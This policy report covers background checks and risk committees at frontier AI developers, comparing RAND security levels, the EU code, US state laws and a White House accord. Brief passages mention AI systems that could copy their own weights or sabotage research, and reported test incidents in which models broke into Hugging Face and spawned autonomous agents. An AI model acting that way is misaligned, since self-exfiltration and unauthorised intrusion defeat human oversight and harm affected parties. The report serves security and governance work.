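# Risk committees and background checks on staff who can reach unreleased AI models

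## What the two safeguards are and which threats they address

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They increasingly have a risk committee, a group usually made up of board members that oversees how the company manages its most serious risks. They also face growing demands to run background checks on people who can reach their unreleased models. In a background check, the company looks into a person's identity, history and ties before giving them access.

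"Unreleased" is slightly misleading here, because it covers any model whose parameters the developer has not published for download. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that includes models already sold as a service. Customers of a commercial chatbot send text and get text back, but the file that produces the answers stays with the company, and the background checks exist largely to protect that file.

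### Parameters and training settings

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that define its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly published models, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone who holds them can therefore reuse or modify the model. Training changes the weights, but they usually stay fixed once the model is in use, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). This means a person can copy the finished model. The file for a frontier model is terabytes in size, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the US research organisation RAND.

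The weights file is worth stealing because a model is very expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures and models are old, but a thief today would still avoid the cost of training. The thief would also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

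The developer can watch how customers use its service and cut some of them off, but it can do neither with a stolen copy on someone else's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers to deploy models safely.

That report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two findings are consistent if "theft" means a break-in and "leak" means that someone with permission to hold the file passed it on. Either way, there is little public evidence, and estimates of the danger rely heavily on expert judgement and on thefts of other things.

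Training settings are the choices people make about how to train a model, including the mix of data, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and the design of the rewards that encourage some behaviours over others. Engineers call some of these settings "hyperparameters". *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI models stored on phones, gives the usual distinction between hyperparameters, which people fix before training starts, and learned parameters, which training updates.

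Someone who steals settings gets a recipe for a model rather than a working one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of model weights with the theft of "insights", a category that includes settings and all other know-how that improves AI systems. A weight file gives the thief a usable capability at once. Know-how can help the thief build several generations of models, but only with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A rival that obtained the method before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

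Know-how is also much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its training recipes are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some are short enough to give away in conversation. Software that can stop several terabytes from leaving a building cannot stop an engineer from remembering a learning rate. Protecting know-how therefore depends more on the character of staff, and so on vetting, than protecting weights does.

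### Who has access, and what they can do with it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, acknowledges that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because building it takes many teams. Developers do not generally publish their access lists, so job titles give only a rough guide to who has access. Researchers choose training settings, start training runs and modify finished models. Infrastructure engineers may never need to look at a model's parameters, but administering the machines that hold them can give the same access. Security staff control keys, permissions and logs, so they may be able to grant access to themselves or others. Contractors tend to have narrower roles, such as testing models or maintaining equipment, but RAND warns that any service worker who can enter a room with a sensitive machine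 offers an attacker a way in.

What these people can do depends on their type of access. A thief needs read access, which lets a person view or copy a model's parameters, or weights, while a saboteur needs write access, which lets a person change them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, notes that insiders face lower barriers than outsiders to stealing weights, poisoning training data or planting triggers, which are cues that make a model misbehave. A saboteur can also change the resulting parameters without opening the weight file, by altering the data or the reward design before a training run.

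Staff may also have a more limited kind of access, the ability to use the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists three harmful outcomes from models inside a company: theft of the weights, sabotage of AI research, and direct misuse, for example in a cyberattack. Someone can misuse a model directly without seeing its weights. This is a more serious worry inside a company than outside, because staff may work with models more capable than any on sale, or with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters.

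Most jobs do not require copying model weights. RAND recommends that even authorised staff work with the weights through a restricted software interface that makes copying difficult. If a developer does this well, fewer staff can easily copy the weights, so fewer need close vetting.

### Before trust, after trust, and the foundations

Personnel security is the older discipline that deals with harm from trusted people. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, set out a simple model of it. (Their main interest is in AI systems that might themselves betray an organisation, but they take the model from experience with humans, and Martin used to head the British government's centre for protective security.) They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An organisation's defences then fall into three groups:

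- *Pre-trust measures* come before the organisation decides to trust someone. Background checks at hiring belong here.
- *In-trust measures* come after it has granted access. They include confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague, and software that flags unusual behaviour or blocks data from leaving.
- *Foundations* support everything else. Governance and culture are the main ones.

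According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a normal pre-employment check covers identity documents, criminal records, education and work history. It may also cover serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities and known links to hostile groups. Many companies check much less, and standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and employment. Gekker and colleagues want AI developers to borrow from the deeper inquiries that governments make for security clearances. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, as the paper discloses.

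Martin and Mercer write that many established practices have only limited evidence behind them, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that a person is about to turn against their organization. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk, but this is not much help in deciding on a single applicant.

Martin and Mercer observe that most known insiders developed their harmful intentions after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If so, an AI developer's background check at hiring screens for the rarer problem. However, they add that the most capable insiders may never come to light. A trained spy with a cover story is presumably better at hiding than an employee with a grudge, so the true share of infiltrators could be higher than the case files suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

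### What a risk committee does

A risk committee reviews what managers report about a model's dangerous capabilities and the protections around it, rather than looking for thieves itself. It can compare those reports with the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. If the committee has the authority, it can then delay or block a decision. To avoid relying entirely on managers' accounts, it may draw on internal audit, a team inside the company that tests whether controls work and reports to the board.

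OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, Delaney and colleagues note, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A risk committee that considered only product launches would have reviewed both models after internal use had begun. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that risk arises from a company's governance as well as from its models and hardware, and that harm can occur even if a model never reaches outside users.

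In Martin and Mercer's terms, the committee is part of the foundations. It can ask whether the vetting is good enough and whether managers have funded it, but it does not vet anyone itself.

### Four threats

Four threats call for different defences. The table gives a rough judgement of what each measure can do.

| Threat | Background check at hiring | Monitoring and limits on access | Risk committee |
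|---|---|---|---|
| A planted applicant | Main defence | Second line | Indirect |
| An employee who turns later | Little help | Main defence | Indirect |
| An outsider using a stolen account | No help | Some help | Indirect |
| A company that knowingly takes too much risk | No help | No help | Main internal defence |

**A planted applicant** joins with hostile intentions, perhaps on behalf of a foreign state. The hiring check can catch this person before they have access to anything. It looks for discrepancies, such as a forged document, an invented employer or a tie the applicant did not declare. A search of criminal records does little by itself, since a competent sponsor will send someone with a clean record or a stolen identity. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A stolen identity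 can pass a records search because the records are genuine but belong to someone else, so the company needs proof that the applicant is the person in the documents.

**An employee who turns later** may have passed an honest and thorough check. Debt, a grievance, ideology, threats or an approach from a foreign intelligence service can all come afterwards. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit belongs in this group. Delaney and colleagues use the categories of means, motive and opportunity. Vetting addresses motive. A company can repeat its checks after hiring, which is called continuous vetting, and Gekker and colleagues recommend doing so periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Access limits and monitoring address opportunity. Google DeepMind plans to give access only to people who need it, only for as long as they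 need it, and to have a dedicated team monitor how they use it. These measures work without anyone having to judge a colleague's motives. They are still no guarantee, and Delaney and colleagues regard foreign agents in particular as formidable and difficult to catch.

**An outsider using a stolen account** mostly escapes both safeguards. The company vetted the employee, whose only mistake may have been falling for a convincing email, and a committee that meets every few weeks cannot spot a false login. The main defense is ordinary cyber security, such as physical security keys that an attacker cannot copy from a distance. However, RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders, and cutting the number of people with access to the weights is one of the most important. This leaves fewer accounts that an attacker could use to reach the weights.

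**A company that knowingly takes too much risk** might release a model despite worrying test results, or put off expensive protections because a competitor is close behind. Background checks don't address this threat, because loyal and carefully vetted staff can still carry out a reckless decision. Someone has to be able to stop the decision, and inside the company that is the risk committee's job. Whether the committee can do it depends on what its members learn, how independent they are of the chief executive, and whether they can block the decision.

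This division leaves out the model itself. AI systems now do a lot of work inside these companies, and a misbehaving one could try to copy its own weights or sabotage research. The EU code counts such behaviour among insider threats. Companies can limit software's access and monitor it, as they can with people, but they cannot run an ordinary background check on it.

### Why the two belong together

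Background checks protect the company from its own staff. A risk committee protects the public from the company's decisions, including how much to spend on guarding against staff. Gekker and colleagues argue that private firms have too little reason to pay for protection against the most capable states, because each further layer costs much more than the last and much of the benefit goes to society. A company that counted only its own losses would stop adding measures when the next one cost more than the trade secrets it was likely to save. If a stolen model could help someone mount a major attack, the public would want the company to spend more.

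A risk committee is the obvious body inside the company to press that point, but its members still answer to the company. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of firms "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They want independent auditors to examine how a developer makes its safety decisions, with access to its governance records and staff.

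## What the EU code, US state laws and the White House accord require

Of the main rule books for frontier developers, only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions background checks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights, but let them choose the methods. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers model testing and audits of controls, and none of its four commitments mentions who may access the weights. The accord does explicitly call for an independent board committee. The EU code treats a committee as the standard way to comply, and the state laws require only that companies describe their internal governance.

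### The legal standing of the EU code

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act leaves the detail to a code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out that detail in ten commitments with technical appendices. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

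Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to show that it meets the Act, although it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses must still meet Article 55, and must show this in some other way to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. EU law therefore requires adequate security, and background checks are one way signatories have agreed to provide it.

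### Who is responsible for risk under Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities and describes an arrangement for each. A company that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate to the risks of its models, is presumed to comply.

- *Oversight* means watching over how the company assesses and reduces risk. It goes to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more suitable independent bodies.
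- *Ownership* means managing the risks day to day. It goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- *Assurance* means telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate. It goes to someone like a head of internal audit, with an audit team behind them and outside help where appropriate.

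A company does not need a committee if it can show that another division of responsibility suits its structure. Small and mid-sized companies can assign oversight mainly to one board member.

Measure 8.1 does not specify how many members the committee needs, how often it meets, what its members should know about AI, or whether it can stop a release. The code's glossary defines "independent external" at some length for outside evaluators, but has no entry for an independent body. A committee of the chief executive's friends that met twice a year could probably satisfy the oversight clause as written.

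Other clauses make such a committee harder to defend. Measure 8.2 requires the board to ensure that everyone responsible for risk has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, with examples such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who take concerns to the authorities. Before selling a model, the company must also send the AI Office a "Model Report" explaining how it decided to go ahead, from which the office ought to be able to tell if the committee played no part.

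The clearest provision in Measure 8.1 is probably the one separating the chief risk officer from research and products. An outsider can check that separation from an organisation chart, but can't check what counts as "suitable" in the same way.

### Whom the vetting clause covers

Appendix 4.4 lists four defences against insiders: background checks, staff training in recognising and reporting insider threats, sandboxes that isolate a model from the systems around it, and checks of training data for tampering. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, presents them as requirements, but a company can replace any of them.

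The checks cover employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access" to unreleased parameters, or to the systems that manage such access. "Might reasonably obtain" includes people who have no permission today but could easily get it, such as an engineer about to join the storage team. The checks also cover administrators who manage access but never open the parameter files. Senior managers are not exempt, since the glossary lists senior management among possible insider threats.

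The clause is less clear about someone who can change training settings but not parameters. Suppose an engineer can edit the file that sets the learning rate and reward design for a training run, but their account cannot read or overwrite the parameters. When the run starts, an automated process reads the file and writes the new parameters. On a narrow reading, only the automated process has write access, so the engineer needs no check. On a broad reading, anyone who decides what the process will write has write access in effect, so the engineer does need one.

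The narrow reading fits the text better. The code says the checks are meant to protect parameters from people trying to get work-related access to them, apparently meaning applicants who seek a job in order to steal them. It lists sabotage of training separately, and the measure it gives there is checking the training data. The best argument for the broad reading is that the code says to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and an engineer who corrupts a reward design can do as much damage as one who edits the parameters.

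Where researchers can load any version of a model, the people who choose settings already have read access and so need a background check. The gap appears in companies that let people choose settings without giving them read access, which is otherwise good security practice. Even there, signatories must reduce the risk of sabotage to training, and the listed measures are a minimum, according to the glossary. Inspecting data would not reveal an altered reward design, so a careful company would also require a second person to approve changes to settings.

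| Person | Does the vetting clause cover them? |
|---|---|
| Engineer who can copy or overwrite the weights | Yes |
| Administrator who grants access to the weights | Yes |
| Contractor who maintains the servers holding the weights | Probably, if the job could lead to access |
| Engineer who can change training settings only | Probably not, on the wording |
| Researcher who knows the training recipe but cannot reach the weights | No |
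| Employee who only sends questions to an unreleased model | Probably not |
| Staff of a cloud provider or outside evaluator | Unclear; it depends on who counts as a contractor |

### What a check has to contain

The code does not specify which records a background check should search, what grounds justify rejecting someone or who should do the checking. Gekker and colleagues found that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs. A company that bought one for each new engineer could fairly claim to have run background checks, but it would find it harder to claim that it had achieved the clause's aim, since a competent foreign intelligence service would send someone with a clean record. EU data protection law restricts how private employers may handle criminal records, which may be one reason the drafters did not specify what the checks should cover.

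The depth of the check should depend on the company's "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, including industrial spies who have already got in, and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must cover foreign intelligence services only if the company "expects" them. A company that leaves them out has much less reason to pay for checks that might expose a trained spy.

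The vetting clause also does not require companies to repeat checks. Companies must review at least every six months who is authorised to access the parameters, but this review covers only permissions. An engineer who passed a check in 2024 and ran into debt in 2026 could keep access through every review.

Appendix 4.5 partly makes up for this with "periodic personnel integrity testing", which is meant to validate the defences against insiders. The code does not define this term either. In policing, an integrity test is usually a staged temptation, such as handing in a wallet full of cash to see if the officer records it all. In recruitment, it is more often a questionnaire about honesty. An AI company could stage an offer from a fake recruiter, or have a colleague ask an employee to break the rules by sharing a copy of a file. This would test how people behave once they have access, which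 a hiring check cannot do. A questionnaire would be cheaper but much weaker for this purpose.

### When a company can skip the checks

A model is exempt from the whole security commitment, including background checks, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible enough, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But when someone publishes a stronger open model, any guarded models that are less capable than it become exempt without their owners doing anything.

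The code does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. For this exemption, it also compares single versions of models, so a half-trained version of a future frontier model might qualify while it is still weaker than a free rival. Someone who stole it would have the product of an expensive training run and could try to finish training it. But the code describes security as running through a model's entire lifecycle, so a company that relied on the exemption in this way would risk the AI Office disagreeing.

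The exemption probably matters more for encryption and storage than for vetting, because a company cannot sensibly vet an engineer for one model but not for the next, particularly when a check takes weeks.

A signatory can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the substitute in the Model Report. For example, instead of vetting everyone in a large group, a company might ensure that no single person could export the weights. It is debatable whether this would protect the weights from a planted applicant as well as a background check would, and the AI Office would have to judge.

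The public may never learn that a company gave unvetted staff access. The AI Office receives the Model Report with redactions only where national security law requires them, but the company publishes at most a summary, which can leave out anything that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets. The report is due only when the model goes on the market, so unvetted staff could have access during months of internal use before any regulator reads the company's justification.

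### Who signed, and what enforcement has looked like

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the EU code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to this report. Meta refused to sign.

The obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Before these powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission in a letter to use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months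 would probably set the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers and is more likely to have seen the letters.) The Commission then announced that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that only about ten of the companies received the questions on safety. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.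 The other letters concerned copyright and training data.

According to Mondaq's summary, the safety questions covered outside testing, monitoring after release, and protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". Background checks would presumably fall under "human" risks. By early November the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Two models generated more than 700 autonomous agents that joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic reported similar events. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed the required reports, but that the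 Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January, according to sources for Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. One likely point of dispute is whether the AI Act's research exemptions cover the break-ins, which happened during internal tests.

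The known enforcement concerns what models did and has not yet tested the vetting clause. A missing background check isn't visible outside the company until something goes wrong. The AI Office may be most likely to learn of one from an employee, and Mätzler notes that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks.

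Among other topics, the framework must cover the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This wording includes both sabotage and theft. The framework must also cover the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its own processes. The statute does not require a background check or a board committee, so a company could comply without describing either, as long as its framework covers the required topics.

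The law has force because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. One that breaks its published commitments, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about keeping them, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promises to vet everyone with access to weights takes on a legal risk each time it misses someone, which it could largely avoid by promising only "appropriate personnel measures."

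SB 53 is also weak on theft. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an insider secretly copied a model and sold it, that part of the definition would apply only if someone was killed or injured as a result. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

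SB 53 gives directors more access to information. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report concerns about catastrophic risk, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer who knew that contractors had access to model weights without background checks could tell the board without going through the head of security.

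Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, which also requires large developers to publish frameworks. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it leaves decisions about vetting and committees to the company.

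### The White House accord

The accord is a two-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU code. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code but are not among the accord's six companies.

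The text, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
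2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The controls cover how models behave. None of the four layers deals with who can copy the weights, so an employee could steal the weights without breaching any layer and still defeat the purpose of all four. A company could choose to include access to weights in its controls, and an auditor could then check it, but the accord does not call for this.

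The accord is firmer than the EU code on risk committees. It calls for a board committee, while the code also accepts another independent body, and it makes the committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. But it does not define "independent" or give the committee authority over launches. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves in regular meetings.

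The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. SpaceX took part in the talks in place of xAI, which it now owns.

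The commitment on boards is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the boards may be reviewing compliance with standards that are only days old. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

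A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The risk of public embarrassment may still have some effect, because the dates are specific. Journalists can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor, though it will take longer to find out whether the auditor is good.

### What internal audit adds

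Both the EU code and the accord rely on some form of internal checking, so that the board has evidence beyond what managers tell it. If the head of security reports that the company has vetted everyone with access to the weights, the committee cannot easily verify this.

An internal auditor could find out in a few days. The auditor would list every account that can read or write the weights, using the storage system and not the security team's spreadsheet, and compare that list with the vetting records. Any large company is likely to have mismatches, such as a contractor who gained access by joining a project group, a researcher whose check was still pending when a deadline came, or an account that still works months after its owner left. The auditor can also test the alarm by copying a dummy file to an unapproved laptop and seeing whether anyone calls.

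The findings then go to the committee. This makes the work more useful than a check by the security team, because managers who have just assured the board that all is well have an obvious reason to play down the exceptions. The EU code therefore separates responsibility for assurance from responsibility for running research and for monitoring risk.

The accord makes this separation less clear, because its internal team has to verify that controls work and also see that problems are fixed. The team can still judge a repair fairly if it only presses managers to make it, but if it designs the repair itself, it will later have to audit its own work. The accord refers to "internal and external auditors" reporting to the committee, so a company could set up a proper audit team, but it could also give the job to the safety engineers who built the controls.

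Better reporting lines cannot change the fact that internal auditors test practice against a standard. If the company's standard for a background check is a criminal-records search, they will confirm that it did the searches, not that a search would catch a spy. A good auditor will raise this problem, but the committee has to decide whether to pay for a better check. External auditors are more independent, though they usually have less time and know less about where the company keeps embarrassing files.

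### How the rules compare

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be vetted | Staff and contractors who have, or might get, access to unreleased parameters | Company decides | Company decides | Not covered |
| Who oversees | Board committee or other independent body, as the standard route | Company describes its own governance | Company describes its own governance | Independent board committee |
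| Who checks | Internal audit or equivalent, with outside help as appropriate; AI Office sees reports | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Company describes its own approach; state office oversees | Internal team and external auditor |
| What happens on breach | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of yearly sales | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No legal penalty |

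Suppose a company that has signed the EU code hires an engineer without a background check, and the engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them abroad, with no immediate harm to anyone. The company must report the theft within five days. The AI Office can then ask why the company didn't vet the engineer and whether it had told the office about a substitute measure. Any fine would be for failing to provide adequate security under the Act, so the company could still argue that its security was adequate in other respects.

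In California, if the company's published framework promised background checks, it has broken its own commitment and could owe up to $1 million, a small amount compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If the framework was vague, the state might have no case. Under the accord, the theft would matter only if the company had chosen controls that covered access to weights.

The accord would be more useful if the same company released a dangerous model against the advice of its own safety staff. The board committee should have received the internal team's findings and would have to explain why it did not act on them. The EU code would also help, because the company has to justify to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable.

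### What the companies' own frameworks add

These rules leave so much to the companies that their published frameworks ought to fill in the detail. The EU code requires a framework to describe who is responsible for risk, but on security it requires only a high-level description of the measures planned for each level of risk. The details of vetting belong in the confidential Model Report, so signatories such as Amazon and Mistral can meet the code without publishing them.

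The companies' 2025 frameworks differed considerably on oversight. Microsoft placed its framework under its existing corporate governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight, which is close to what the EU code later described. Under Google's February 2025 framework, response plans for dangerous capabilities went to internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Such a council may know far more about AI than a board committee does, but it is part of the management structure it is supposed to question.

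Under Meta's framework, if a model reached the "high" risk level, Meta would limit access to a core research team and add protections against hacking and theft. xAI aimed for security good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. Neither commitment specifies what the company will check about a person before granting access. xAI's also doesn't cover foreign states, which are the most likely sponsors of a planted employee.

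## RAND's security levels and proposals for graded vetting

The EU code asks for background checks but does not say how thorough they should be. The most detailed public guidance starts with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report in which RAND defined five security levels for AI developers, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 keeps all the measures from SL1 to SL3. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to seizing a data centre with soldiers. It offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a certification scheme.

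### What each level asks about staff

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic security training; access to weights only for relevant groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Regular training and fake phishing emails; the whole relevant development team may have access |
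| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access; caps on access; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A more advanced insider-threat programme; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret material |

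RAND first includes background checks at SL3. It acknowledges that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company at SL2, so a developer can do ordinary cybersecurity well and still have little protection against its own engineers.

SL3 is close to the EU code's Security Goal, but RAND also wants the company to screen people every six months if they can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. The code's six-monthly review covers only permissions.

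RAND also limits how many people may have access, which the code does not. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights, and only through a system that limits how much data comes out. No more than 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network cut off from the outside, and no more than 20 may make copies. These limits are expert judgement, so a difference as small as 20 versus 25 people means little.

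Limiting how much data each person can take out matters as much as limiting how many people have access. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a thief using one account would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. A compressed or partial copy might be good enough, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would take about eight years to copy. But an attacker who controlled 100 accounts could copy that much in a month, unless the company also capped the total.

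The insider-threat programme at SL3 relies heavily on colleagues reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. This finding is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it covers only people who were caught, and odd behaviour is easier to recognise afterwards.

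The experts agreed less about security above SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most about measures likely to damage productivity and culture. RAND's advice on staff is therefore least settled on how to defend against foreign intelligence services, the attackers against whom deep vetting matters most. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need government help to do so.

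### What has extended RAND's levels

Later work has built on RAND's 2024 report without replacing it. That report covered only theft of weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five parallel levels for protecting know-how. Their main recommendation is to divide that knowledge so that few people hold a complete recipe. Controls on insiders begin at the third level, and the top two may require isolated buildings and intensive vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

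The most detailed extension comes from the SL5 Task Force, which aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists a personnel working group among the task force's technical teams. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

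Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published the task force's first draft in March. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers sabotage and stolen research as well as stolen weights, and sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels:

- *All levels* fill in a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one that the US government uses for security clearances.
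- *Level 3* adds a duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs.
- *Level 4* adds interviews with the employee and with referees, and notice of travel.
- *Level 5*, for custodians of the weights, adds the closest monitoring and restrictions after the person leaves.

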